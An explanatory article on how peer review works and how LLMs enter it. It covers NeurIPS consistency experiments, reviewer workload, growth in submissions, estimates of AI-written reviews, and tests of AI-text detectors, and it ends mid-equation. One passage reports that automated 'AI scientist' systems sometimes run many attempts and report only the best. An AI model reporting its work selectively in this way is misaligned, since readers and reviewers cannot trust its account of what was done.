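# Who Checks AI-Assisted Science When Reviewers May Be AI Systems

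## How scientific papers are checked, and where AI enters

In peer review, other researchers in the same field judge a research paper before a journal or conference publishes it. Journals began consulting outside reviewers in the mid-nineteenth century, but the practice became common only in the mid-twentieth, and *Nature* formally adopted it in 1967. Scientists rely on peer review most when they read outside their specialty. They cannot check such work themselves, so they trust that someone competent has read it and found no serious fault.

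Large language models (LLMs) put that trust in question. These AI systems, such as ChatGPT and Claude, are trained on text and can read a paper and write about it. Researchers now use them to carry out studies, write papers and review other people's papers, so a published paper may have had fewer careful human readers than its audience assumes.

### From submission to decision at a journal

The author sends a manuscript to a journal, where an editor looks at it first. The editor may reject it without sending it to reviewers, which is called a desk rejection. Common reasons are that the subject does not fit the journal, the contribution is too small, or the manuscript does not meet the journal's technical requirements. When World Bank researchers compared economics journals in 2017, desk rejection rates ranged from 21% to 66%.

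If the manuscript passes the initial check, the editor invites reviewers, usually two or three, chosen for their expertise and independence from the authors. Many decline. The Transmitter's *Lack of reviewers threatens robustness of neuroscience literature* reports a survey of editors at major neuroscience journals in 2024 and 2025, in which reviewers accepted only 20 to 50 percent of requests. Those who agree write a report on the paper's weaknesses and recommend acceptance, revision or rejection. The editor usually follows the recommendation but doesn't have to. Authors invited to revise answer the reviewers point by point, and the editor then decides.

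Reviewers are normally anonymous to the authors, and double-blind review also hides the authors' names from the reviewers. Reviewer anonymity lets a junior researcher criticise a senior one without fear of retaliation, but it also means the author can't tell who wrote a review or how they wrote it.

### From submission to decision at a machine learning conference

The main computer science conferences review full papers, and acceptance counts as final publication. In many other sciences, a conference talk previews work that a journal will publish later. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers often rank the main computer science conferences level with journals or above them.

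A conference also works to a fixed calendar, with one submission deadline and one decision date for all papers. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), who ran the 2021 programme of NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, one of the largest in machine learning), describe its stages in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. Authors submitted 9,122 papers by 28 May. On 3 August they received their first reviews, at least three for nearly every paper, and had a week to reply. Reviewers then discussed the papers among themselves and with the authors, and decisions went out on 28 September. The conference accepted 2,334 papers, or 25.6%.

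More than 8,000 unpaid reviewers took part. Senior researchers served as the 708 area chairs, each overseeing the reviews of a set of papers. An area chair helps find reviewers, monitors the quality of their reports, leads the discussion, writes a summary and recommends a decision. This is much of what a journal editor does, but on a tighter schedule. The 95 senior area chairs compared standards across area chairs and discussed borderline papers, and four program chairs made the final decisions. Papers can be desk-rejected here too, mainly for breaking the submission rules.

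Submissions have since outgrown the supply of volunteers. ICML 2026 (the International Conference on Machine Learning) received 24,661 papers and drew on 17,886 reviewers. Some were reciprocal reviewers, qualified authors who must review other papers as a condition of submitting their own. They have a stake in completing their reviews but may have no interest in the papers, and organisers enforce the duty with penalties. ICML can desk-reject a reviewer's own submissions if the reviewer violates its rules on LLM use.

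### What reviewers judge, and what they take on trust

Reviewers mainly judge whether a paper is correct, whether it is new and whether it matters. On the ICML 2026 form, which Kim and colleagues reproduce, they score these from 1 to 4 as soundness, originality and significance, and score presentation on the same scale. For soundness, they consider whether the evidence supports the claims, the proofs are correct and the experiments suit the question. Originality can come from a new method or from new insight into an old one. Reviewers then give an overall recommendation from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept) and list questions whose answers might change it.

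The same form and its instructions allow reviewers to leave much of a paper unchecked. ICML expects reviewers to read the whole body of a paper but not necessarily the appendices, where authors in this field often put full proofs and experimental details. Reviewers also rate their own confidence on a five-point scale. By choosing any of the three lowest levels, a reviewer admits to not having carefully checked the mathematics or other details, but can still recommend acceptance. Even a high rating may not indicate a better review, since an earlier experiment that Kim and colleagues cite found no correlation between reviewers' stated confidence or expertise and the measured quality of their reviews.

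The form has no question that calls for rerunning an experiment or looking up each reference. One question is whether an expert could reproduce the results from the description, but a reviewer can answer that by reading. Reviewers mostly trust that the authors ran the experiments they describe and that the works they cite exist and support the point. A conscientious reviewer can therefore miss an invented reference or an experiment that never took place.

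### How reliable human reviewers are

AI reviewers have to be compared with human review as it works in practice, and the best evidence on how consistent human review is comes from NeurIPS. Cortes and Lawrence ran a first experiment in 2014, when they chaired the programme, and describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They picked about 170 of 1,678 submissions at random and had two separate committees judge each one.

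Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated the test on a larger scale in 2021. They duplicated 10% of submissions at random and gave each copy its own reviewers, area chair and senior area chair, none of whom knew about the experiment. Submitting authors knew and were told to answer each set of reviews independently. After early withdrawals and desk rejections, 882 papers remained.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
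| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

If two committees each accept a paper with probability *p*, regardless of its content, they disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). In 2021 the committees accepted 22.7% of the duplicated papers on average, so random decisions would have led them to disagree on 35.1% of those papers. The real committees disagreed less often than that (second row), but their rate was closer to the random baseline than to zero. A second committee would have replaced about half of the list of accepted papers (fourth row), compared with 77% for random decisions.

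The 23% disagreement rate may be slightly too low, because it counts as agreement 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing their reviews. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 203 of 764, or 26.6%, though both committees would presumably have rejected many of the withdrawn papers. Some authors also put their effort into answering only the more favourable set of reviews, which may have increased disagreement.

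When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked area chairs and senior area chairs about the papers on which the two committees disagreed, 48% of the answers described a borderline case with no real dispute. In other cases, experts differed over how much a contribution was worth, which a second committee cannot settle. In a third group, one committee had found an incorrect proof, a flawed method or closely related earlier work that the other had missed. These cases are more troubling for anyone who treats review as a check on correctness. The program chairs rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because they believed each had a fatal flaw.

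Growth does not seem to have made this worse, since submissions rose more than fivefold between the two experiments and the results barely changed. But greater selectivity might make it worse. The two committees chose 29 and 25 of the duplicated papers for special presentation at the conference, and only three papers were on both lists.

Two committees can agree and still be wrong, since both can overlook the same mistake. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and his team tested reviewers' accuracy by planting errors in three papers: one blatant, one less apparent and one extremely subtle. For the blatant error, 54 of 79 reviewers made no comment on the affected sections, 19 thought that part sound and one remarked that it looked fishy, according to *Nihar Shah on LLMs, peer review and science integrity* (Makkuni, 2025), a student newspaper's report of a talk by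 Shah. Makkuni does not account for the other five. Kim and colleagues also report that one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw. GPT-4, an LLM from 2023, caught the blatant error in every run but found the less apparent one only when the team directed it to the right part of the paper.

One in 79 is much worse than the rate found in other tests. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), an overview of research by AI systems, reviewers in controlled trials found between a quarter and a third of the errors or weaknesses that experimenters had inserted, and training helped little. These trials are a safer guide to how much reviewers catch, because Shah's test used only one blatant error. That test is better taken as a warning about how badly review can fail in one case.

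Judging reviewers by how many errors they find can also be unfair. Richard Smith, a former editor of the *British Medical Journal*, once inserted eight errors into a paper and sent it to 300 reviewers, none of whom found more than five. One reviewer later explained in a letter to *Times Higher Education* that they had named three fatal flaws, called the paper unpublishable and offered a fuller list on request. That reviewer would score at most three out of eight, yet the review gave an editor enough reason to reject the paper. This defence doesn't apply to the 19 reviewers in Shah's test who thought the flawed passage was sound.

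Peer review also misses errors that nobody planted. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used a checker built on the LLM GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in formulas, derivations, calculations, figures and tables in papers from leading AI conferences and journals. Human experts examined 316 of the mistakes it flagged and confirmed 263. All 263 had remained in the papers after peer review, though objective mistakes are not necessarily serious.

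### Four places where AI enters

AI can enter this process when someone does the research, writes the paper, reviews it under their own name, or commissions an official review.

At the research stage, an AI system may do anything from a single calculation to the whole project. Makkuni reports Shah's account of "AI scientists", systems that take a broad direction, generate hypotheses, design experiments and write a paper. Shah's team found that such systems sometimes run many attempts and report only the best. People do this too, and in either case the reviewer sees the finished paper, not the discarded runs.

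Using an LLM to write a paper is separate from using one to do the research, because an author can use an LLM to describe work that people did with care. ICML 2026 allowed authors to use LLMs for both. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites early measurements that associate detected use of generative AI with 36 to 60% more preprints, which researchers post online before review. AI may not have caused the difference, since productive authors may have adopted the tools sooner.

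An undisclosed AI review is a review written wholly or largely by an AI system that a person submits under their own name. The area chair will count it as an independent human opinion. It differs from polishing, in which the reviewer forms the judgement and an LLM improves the wording. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) uses data from ICLR 2026, another large machine learning conference, where detection software labelled 21% of reviews as AI-generated. The label does not show whether the reviewer disclosed any AI use or had read the paper first.

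Journals and conferences can also commission official AI reviews, labeled so that authors and area chairs know an AI wrote them. The 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) added AI reviews to the human ones and left the decisions to people. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* is introducing an AI reviewer that assesses only soundness. EMNLP, a conference on language processing, is testing several systems in 2026 and shows their reviews only to authors, after the authors have replied to the human reviewers.

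A single paper can involve several of these uses. An author might submit a manuscript that an LLM drafted and nobody read closely. Several reviewers, pressed for time, might then give it to LLMs and submit the output. The area chair relies on those reviews and may also use an LLM, as 75 area chairs told Kim and colleagues they had done at ICML 2026. Each person can reasonably assume that another has read the paper carefully, and the conference's records will contain the usual reviews, discussion and decision even if nobody has.

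The other difficulty is that similar systems may then write and judge the same work. Several human reviewers are useful partly because they notice different things. An LLM reviewer may miss the same problems as the LLM that helped write the paper, or favor its style. When Baumann and colleagues had an LLM rewrite papers without human oversight, AI reviewers' scores rose by 0.45 points on average, although the rewrites added no new scientific results. An author who did the same would, they say, break no current conference policy, and could openly describe it as using AI to improve the writing.

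## The number of papers and the capacity to review them

A journal or conference has enough reviewing capacity if it meets this condition:

papers × reviews per paper ≤ reviewers × reviews each can do well

The main track of ICML 2026 had 23,918 papers and 17,310 reviewers, who wrote 90,822 reviews, according to Kim and colleagues. That is an average of 3.8 reviews per paper and 5.2 per reviewer. These figures don't show whether the conference had enough capacity to review the papers well, because reviewers who are short of time can still write the required number of reviews by spending less time on each paper.

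If each review took one hour, the conference's reviewers would spend 90,822 hours in total, or about 50 years of full-time work at 1,800 hours a year. If a careful review takes four hours, the average reviewer spends 21 hours. If it takes eight, the total is 42 hours, more than a normal working week. Reviewers do this work without pay, on top of a job. These review times are assumptions and exclude later discussion with authors and other reviewers. In the ICML survey, reviewers who admitted to improper or doubtful LLM use often blamed workload and time pressure.

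### Growth in papers and in reviewers

ICML received 6,538 submissions in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026, almost a fourfold increase. Over the same period, submissions to CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, rose from 3,182 to 6,730. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that AAAI submissions rose from about 15,000 for the 2025 conference to more than 30,000 for 2026. NeurIPS received 9,467 submissions in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

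At NeurIPS, recruitment has kept pace with submissions:

| | NeurIPS 2021 | NeurIPS 2025 | ICML 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 9,122 | 21,575 | 24,661 |
| Reviewers | over 8,000 | 20,518 | 17,886 |
| Papers per reviewer | about 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Papers per area chair | 12.9 | 13.0 | 14.3 |

AAAI's committee grew faster than its submissions, nearly tripling in a year to more than 28,000 members for 2026. A shortage of experienced reviewers is therefore a bigger risk than a shortage of people. In 2025 the NeurIPS chairs had to choose more area chairs from people who nominated themselves, and more of the area chairs were new to the role. The conference now draws authors from fields as far apart as statistical physics and psychology, and even experienced reviewers struggle with some new topics. In the ICML survey, 36% of respondents did not yet have a doctorate, though award-winning reviewers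 were overrepresented, so the figure for the whole reviewer pool may differ.

The NeurIPS chairs believe that growth has made decisions noisier, but they didn't measure the noise. The duplicate-committee experiments showed no increase in noise between 2014 and 2021, though NeurIPS has more than doubled in size since then. The chairs also noticed reviewers raising their scores just to end a long exchange with the authors, then staying silent or critical in private discussion with the area chair.

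Submission counts also include papers that have been through review before. ICML accepted 26.6% of its 2026 submissions. The rest were rejected or withdrawn, and many of them can go to the next conference. In the extreme case where authors resubmitted every paper until a conference accepted it, with the same 26.6% chance each time, the average paper would go through nearly four rounds and receive about 14 reviews.

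Journals have to persuade each reviewer separately. The Transmitter reported that neuroscience reviewers accept 20 to 50 percent of invitations, so an editor who wants three reviewers must send 6 to 15 on average.

The management journal *Organization Science* received 42% more submissions between January 2024 and November 2025 than between January 2022 and November 2023, according to *More Versus Better*, a paper by its AI task force (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026). The task force calls the earlier period "before ChatGPT", but ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the comparison may understate the change since its release. The journal responded by increasing its deputy editors from six to eleven and its active senior editors from about 30 to 60. This kept the load per reviewer steady, but some deputy editors now handle more than 250 manuscripts a year.

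### How much of the growth is due to AI

AI can't have caused all of this growth, since NeurIPS submissions rose more than fivefold between 2014 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024. The preprints came from arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities). To build a detector, they had the LLM GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared the word frequencies of the originals and the rewrites. They treated an author as an LLM adopter from the month of the first abstract that the detector flagged. They then compared changes in adopters' monthly output with the output of similar authors who had no flagged abstracts.

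LLM adoption was associated with 36.2% more preprints on arXiv, 52.9% more on bioRxiv and 59.8% more on SSRN. Estimates by field and author background ranged from 23.7% for arXiv authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries to 89.3% for bioRxiv authors with Asian names at institutions in Asia. Names are a crude guide to someone's first language, but the pattern fits the idea that LLMs save the most time for people who write in a second language.

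LLMs may not have caused the increase, since a researcher with several projects to write up has more reason to start using one. The detector also analyzes only abstracts, misses LLM text that authors have edited heavily, and can't identify which co-author used the LLM.

Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, found a further problem in how the study dates adoption, which it does from an author's first flagged paper. Suppose an author always averages one paper a month, and each paper has a 20% chance of being flagged regardless of its wording. The month before the first flag has no flagged papers by definition, so it tends to have fewer papers than average. If output varies randomly around a mean *μ* (a Poisson distribution) and the chance of a flag is *p*, the expected output in that month is *μ*(1 − *p*), here 0.8 papers.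 Later months return to the average of one, so output appears to rise by 25% from the month before adoption.

Renault and colleagues tested the study's method on 100,000 simulated authors whose productivity never changed. It found a significant rise in 99.8% of cases, compared with 4.9% when they assigned adoption dates at random. In the real arXiv data, they then flagged papers for ordinary words that don't indicate LLM use ("data", "paper" or "find"). This produced an average rise of about 45%, close to the 43% they obtained with their own version of the LLM detector. Applying that detector to the period before ChatGPT still produced a rise of about 12%. They argue that this method can't distinguish an effect of LLMs from no effect, but they don't claim that LLMs have none.

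In August, the original team, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), replied in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* that the distortion is real but too small to explain their result. They point out that its size depends on how many papers are flagged, so a fair comparison needs a meaningless flag that marks as many papers as the detector does. When both flagged 14.7% of papers, the detector still gave the larger estimate, by a margin equivalent to about 13% more papers.

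They also tried designs that the dating problem can't affect in the same way. In one, they identified adopters from 2023 abstracts and compared their output in the first half of 2024 with the first half of 2022. Output rose by 17%, or 25% with a stricter detection threshold, but there was no control group, so some of the increase may reflect general growth in submissions. In another, they compared newly flagged authors with authors who had posted the same number of papers that month but had not yet been flagged, and found a difference of about 7%. They regard this as a lower bound because some of the comparison group later became adopters.

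After this exchange, a positive association still looks likely, but the original study's percentages are a poor guide to its size. The range of 7% to 25% has better support, though it may partly reflect who adopts LLMs and when. The team does not claim that any of its estimates are causal.

These figures are also hard to apply to machine learning conferences, because the study left out the core AI subfields and its data end in June 2024, before much stronger LLMs arrived. Even if every author had increased output by 89.3%, the highest original estimate, submissions would have slightly less than doubled, while ICML's nearly quadrupled. Unless LLMs have a far larger effect in this field, most of the growth must have other sources, such as new authors and resubmitted papers.

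At *Organization Science*, Gartenberg and colleagues attribute nearly all of the recent increase in submissions to AI-generated writing. They scored abstracts with Pangram, an AI-text detector. After ChatGPT's release, the number of submissions scoring up to 15% fell, while the number with higher scores rose by more. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because submissions would also move from the low-scoring group to the others if authors began using an LLM to word papers they would have submitted anyway.

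In 2005 the University of Texas at Dallas launched a ranking of business schools by their publications in selected journals, and some schools then published much more in those journals. Gartenberg and colleagues matched 48 of these schools with 48 that had similar earlier records but responded less. After ChatGPT's release, monthly submissions per school rose by 0.10 more at the responsive schools than at the others, or about one extra paper a year. Almost all of the difference was in papers with AI scores above 15%. Without schools in mainland China and Hong Kong, the difference fell to 0.07. A school's response to the ranking is a rough measure of its incentives, but the result suggests that LLMs add the most papers where careers depend on publication counts.

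Reviewers may also receive rougher papers because of LLMs. *The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which LLMs make researchers' time more valuable. Where LLMs mainly speed up writing and analysis, as in fieldwork-based subjects, a larger share of investigations may end in publication. Where they help researchers find the best projects, as in some technical fields, researchers become choosier about what to develop. In either case, researchers have less reason to keep improving a result that is already publishable.

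### What reciprocal reviewing can fix

Reciprocal reviewing makes the supply of reviewers grow with the number of papers. Suppose the authors supply *f* reviewers for every paper, and each can do *c* reviews well. The number of papers then cancels out of the capacity condition:

reviews per paper ≤ *f* × *c*

With one reviewer for every paper, each would need to do 3.8 reviews to match ICML's coverage. The ICML main track had only 0.72 reviewers per paper, including those who were not reciprocal reviewers, so the average load was 5.2 reviews. Conferences can't always get one reviewer per paper, because some authors submit several papers and some papers have no qualified author. But as long as the number of reviewers per paper stays constant, a conference can double in size without giving anyone more reviews.

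The rule also brings in reviewers who know new topics, since people who submit papers on those topics must review. It can't make them experienced, though, and it doesn't supply the senior researchers needed as area chairs.

It does even less for motivation. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 307 CHI reviewers, whose main reasons for reviewing were to encourage good research, give back to the community and learn about new work. Someone who reviews only to protect their own submission has none of these reasons and may do the minimum that avoids a penalty. Penalties can deter the worst neglect, and in 2025 NeurIPS rejected 11 papers because a co-author had been grossly negligent as a reviewer. But reviewers can now meet the minimum without reading the paper, because an LLM can produce a passable review in minutes.

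### Other ways to reduce the load

Most other proposals would reduce the number of papers or increase the supply of reviews. The editor-in-chief of *Organization Science* thinks journals should go further and redesign from scratch how they evaluate research, according to *Analysis reveals AI's impact on research, journals*, an interview published by Washington University in St. Louis.

A limit on papers per author makes prolific authors choose their best work, and they know better than any editor which of their papers are weakest. It would also stop individuals from using LLMs to submit dozens of papers. But it doesn't address growth in the number of authors (76,159 at ICML 2026), and a large research group could spread its papers among its members.

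**Fees and paid reviewers.** A submission fee discourages authors from sending papers that have little chance of acceptance. It also burdens authors with little funding the most, unless the organisers waive it for them. The money could pay reviewers. At an illustrative $100 per review, ICML's 3.8 reviews per paper would require a fee of about $380, and reviewing the main track would cost $9.1 million. AAAI's official AI reviews cost less than $1 per paper, so human reviewing would look expensive if conferences had to pay for it. Payment might persuade more people to accept invitations to review, but it can't quickly create more specialists. If only one journal paid, it might just draw specialists away from the others.

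**Limits on preprint servers** could spare readers some poor unreviewed papers, but they would do little to reduce reviewers' workload, because authors can usually submit to a journal or conference without posting a preprint first.

**Triage by editors.** After ChatGPT's release, *Organization Science* desk-rejected 2,240 of 4,715 manuscripts, sparing reviewers almost half of them. Editors probably didn't know which texts an LLM had written, but they rejected 69.6% of manuscripts with AI scores above 70%, compared with 43.7% of those with scores up to 15%. But when Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author, the AI score no longer had a significant effect on decisions. Heavy LLM use may therefore be more common among authors who write weaker papers, and an editor who rejected papers for a high score alone would turn away some good ones.

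Editors also cannot rely on polished prose as a sign of quality. Kusumegi and colleagues found that more complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference for preprints without signs of LLM use, but a lower chance for LLM-assisted preprints. Review scores at ICLR 2024 followed the same pattern. An editor therefore has to judge a paper's substance, which takes longer than judging how well it reads.

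AAAI reviews papers in two phases. Each paper gets at least two human reviews in the first phase, and only those that pass get more. If half the papers passed and received two further reviews each, the average would be three reviews per paper instead of four. But authors rejected in the first phase cannot answer a mistaken review.

Manuscripts that one journal screens out can also add to the work of another. Gartenberg and colleagues searched for manuscripts that *Organization Science* had rejected and found that 1.9% of those with AI scores above 70% had appeared in other journals, compared with 0.8% of those with the lowest scores. The 1.9% is only about eight papers, none of them in a selective journal, and many rejected manuscripts may still be under review elsewhere.

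## How many reviews are written by AI, and how this is measured

Conference organizers don't know how many of their reviews an LLM wrote. Researchers have estimated the number from word frequencies across a whole set of reviews, by running an AI-text detector on each review, and by asking reviewers. The best-known results are 6.5% to 16.9% of review text at four conferences in the first year after ChatGPT's release, 21% of reviews at ICLR 2026, and 53% of reviewers in a 2025 survey. These figures don't form a trend, because the first is a share of text, the second of reviews, and the third of people.

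### Estimating the share of AI text across many reviews

Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, avoided judging individual reviews. They treated all the sentences in a conference's reviews as a mixture:

(1 − *α*)*P* + *αQ*

*P* is the probability distribution of sentences that scientists write, *Q* is the distribution of sentences that an LLM writes, and *α*, the quantity being estimated, is the share of AI sentences.

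For *P*, they used ICLR reviews from 2018 to 2022, before ChatGPT existed. For *Q*, they gave an LLM papers along with the conference's reviewing instructions and had it write reviews. They then counted how often each adjective appeared in the two kinds of sentence, because adjectives gave steadier results than other words. If a share *p*(*t*) of human sentences contains the adjective *t*, the probability of a sentence *x* is:

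*P*(*x*) = ∏ *p*(*t*) over adjectives in *x* × ∏ (1 − *p*(*t*)) over adjectives not in *x*

*Q*(*x*) has the same form. The estimate is the value of *α* that makes the actual reviews most probable, which means maximising the sum of log[(1 − *α*)*P*(*x*) + *αQ*(*x*)] over all sentences.

Suppose an adjective appears in 1 of every 1,000 human sentences and 20 of every 1,000 AI sentences. If it appears in 3 of every 1,000 sentences in new reviews, *α* is (3 − 1)/(20 − 1), or about 10.5%. The full method combines such evidence from all adjectives. Some real shifts were much larger than the threefold rise in this example. At ICLR 2024, "meticulous" became 34.7 times as likely to appear in a sentence.

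When Liang and colleagues tested the method on mixtures with a known share of AI text, its error stayed below 1.8 percentage points for ICLR and NeurIPS reviews and below 2.4 points for CoRL, a robotics conference. They then applied it to real reviews:

| Conference | Last reviews before ChatGPT | First reviews after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 1.6% | 10.6% |
| NeurIPS | 1.9% | 9.1% |
| CoRL | 2.4% | 6.5% |
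| EMNLP | no data | 16.9% |

The figures in the middle column are errors, since nobody could have used ChatGPT for those reviews. The rise between the columns is therefore a better guide to AI use than the later figure alone.

When ChatGPT only corrected typos and grammar in human reviews, the method's estimate rose slightly, but not significantly. When an LLM expanded a short outline into a full review, however, the method counted the result as AI text. Liang and colleagues think such expansion could explain much of what they found, and they don't believe many reviewers had ChatGPT write whole reviews.

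The estimate also can't show who used an LLM. A figure of 10.6% could mean that LLMs wrote about a tenth of the reviews entirely, or a tenth of the sentences in every review. But the estimated share was higher in reviews submitted within three days of the deadline, in those with low stated confidence, and among reviewers who replied less to authors. It was lower in reviews containing "et al.", a sign that the reviewer cited other work. This pattern fits reviewers using an LLM to save time, though the same people might have written thin reviews without one.

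These estimates are now mainly of historical interest. *Q* describes the writing of 2023 LLMs, so using it today would miss text from newer systems that favour other adjectives. Anyone repeating the estimate would need reference reviews from the LLMs that reviewers use now, but could not be certain which ones those are.

### Running a detector on each review

A detector gives a verdict on each text. The simplest kind measures how predictable the wording is. It passes the review through a language model, which assigns each word a probability given the words before it, and averages the logarithms:

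(1/*n*) × Σ log *p*(word *i* | earlier words)

LLMs tend to produce probable words, so a language model usually assigns higher probabilities to their text than to human text. Two open-source detectors refine this measure. Fast-DetectGPT compares the words in the text with alternatives a model could have produced, and Binoculars compares the probabilities from two models.

The commercial detectors Pangram and GPTZero are classifiers trained on large collections of human and AI text. Pangram's training set pairs human texts with very similar AI texts, which should make the classifier learn differences in style rather than subject.

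ICLR publishes its reviews, so outsiders can run AI detectors on them. In November 2025, Graham Neubig, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University who suspected that an LLM had written some of the reviews of his paper, offered a reward for an analysis of the conference's reviews. Pangram Labs, which sells an AI detector, did the analysis. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, reports that 15,899 reviews were fully AI-generated and that over half of all reviews showed some AI involvement. Emi gives only an approximate total of 70,000 reviews. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025), citing an article in *Nature*, gives a total of 75,800, of which 15,899 is about 21%.

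For this count, Pangram used a model called EditLens, which sorts text into five categories: fully human-written, lightly, moderately or heavily AI-edited, and fully AI-generated. As a control, Emi ran it on ICLR reviews from 2022. EditLens wrongly labelled about 1 in 1,000 as lightly edited, 1 in 5,000 as moderately edited, 1 in 10,000 as heavily edited, and none as fully AI-generated. If these rates held in 2026, almost none of the 15,899 reviews would have been written without any AI help.

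The control can't show how EditLens handles reviews written partly by people and partly by AI, because reviewers in 2022 didn't yet have ChatGPT to polish or expand their writing. By 2026, many reviews were probably written this way.

### How detectors classify partly human reviews

Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, built a test set in which they knew how much an LLM had contributed to each review. They began with 3,499 human reviews of 1,086 papers, all from 2017 or earlier. They then had LLMs produce four other kinds of review for the same papers:

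- **Basic prompt.** The LLM received the paper and the conference's reviewing guidelines.
- **Elaborate prompt.** The LLM also received published advice on how to review well.
- **Expanded notes.** The LLM received the paper, the guidelines and the key points of a human review, and elaborated on those points. On average, 163 words of notes became a review of 679 words.
- **Polished.** The LLM received only a human review and improved its grammar, flow and clarity, with instructions to preserve the content.

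Saha and colleagues also put 2,000 reviews through a "humanizer", a tool that rewrites AI text to evade detectors, which brought the total to 50,156. The table gives the percentage of reviews that each detector labelled "AI" in the harder part of the test. That part used five LLMs, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and at least four prompts for each kind of review. Pangram and GPTZero can also label a review "Mixed", which doesn't count as "AI" here.

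| Kind of review | Pangram | GPTZero | Fast-DetectGPT | LogLikelihood | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, basic prompt | 97.0 | 96.0 | 72.1 | 46.0 | 21.6 |
| AI, elaborate prompt | 99.3 | 95.8 | 68.2 | 40.9 | 22.3 |
| Expanded from human notes | 92.6 | 89.4 | 63.1 | 30.5 | 14.1 |
| Human, polished by an LLM | 3.1 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Human | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

LogLikelihood (the simple averaging method described above) and Binoculars rarely mistake human reviews for AI ones, but they miss most AI reviews. Fast-DetectGPT catches more but still misses about three in ten, although it was nearly perfect on reviews by the older GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* (Yu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) had also found single reviews hard to classify in tests of 18 detectors using a collection of 788,984 AI-written reviews.

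Pangram and GPTZero are much better at separating purely human reviews from purely AI ones. The zero for Pangram may slightly understate its error rate, since the human reviews come from a public dataset that could have been in its training data. Pangram's documentation gives a false-positive rate of about 1 in 10,000 for human text.

Pangram and GPTZero, the two commercial detectors, each label about 3% of human-written reviews polished by an LLM as AI. Saha and colleagues checked by hand that the LLM had added no technical content to the flagged reviews, so these labels are mistakes. The rate depends on which LLM did the polishing. For Pangram it was 0.5% with GPT-5 and 5.5% with Qwen-3-30B, and for GPTZero it was 1.3% and 9.2%.

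Pangram's labels also depend on the form of help. Of 100 human reviews edited with the writing assistant Grammarly, with every suggestion accepted, Pangram labelled none "AI" and 11 "Mixed". It labelled 2.4% of reviews "AI" when the polishing prompt included personal style rules, such as British spelling and no semicolons. Machine translation, which many reviewers need, also produced false positives. When Saha and colleagues translated reviews into Chinese and back, Pangram labelled 1.1% or 4.5% as AI, depending on which of two services handled each direction.

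All these tests assume that the reviewer uses a careful prompt to polish the review. If the reviewer also uploads the paper, sets a generous word limit or doesn't tell the LLM to preserve the content, the LLM may add new criticisms. When reviews were polished with such careless prompts, Pangram labelled about 20% of them as AI. A reviewer who submits such a review may believe that the LLM only improved the wording.

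When an LLM expanded a person's main points into a review, Pangram labelled 92.6% of the results "AI" and only 5.8% "Mixed". This is expected because the LLM wrote nearly all the sentences. A detector analyses only the finished wording, which doesn't show whether the opinions came from the reviewer.

**Humanized reviews.** On the easier part of the test, Pangram labelled 100% of basic-prompt reviews "AI". After the humanizing tool Undetectable AI rewrote them, Pangram labelled 44.6% "AI" and 48.2% "Mixed". GPTZero still caught 86.7% of these humanized reviews, but it labelled 65.6% of humanized versions of polished reviews as AI, up from 3.0% before humanizing. Reviewers who humanize a polished review to avoid a false accusation may therefore make one more likely. The open-source detectors classified every humanized review as human.

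Because organisers have the paper under review, Saha and colleagues also tried giving the open-source detectors parts of it as context. This raised Fast-DetectGPT's detection of basic-prompt reviews from 72.1% to 75.3%, but also raised false positives on polished reviews from 4.6% to 9.5%. Comparing each review with 45 AI reviews of the same paper worked no better and misclassified at least 4% of polished reviews and 2% of purely human ones.

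A classifier trained only on peer reviews looked more promising. It caught 99.9% of expanded notes and misclassified 1.4% of polished reviews when the LLMs in the test were also in its training data. When the researchers left Qwen-3-30B out of the training data, the classifier misclassified 11.5% of the reviews polished by that LLM. Organisers would face the same problem whenever reviewers switched to a new LLM.

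### Correcting the ICLR figure

These error rates make it possible to check what the 21% could contain. Let *a* be the share of ICLR reviews that an LLM wrote without human input, *e* the share expanded from human notes and *h* the share polished by an LLM. Pangram labelled 98.3% of fully AI-generated reviews "AI" in the test, averaged over the basic and elaborate prompts. If its error rates carry over to ICLR, the flagged share is:

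0.21 = 0.983*a* + 0.926*e* + 0.031*h*

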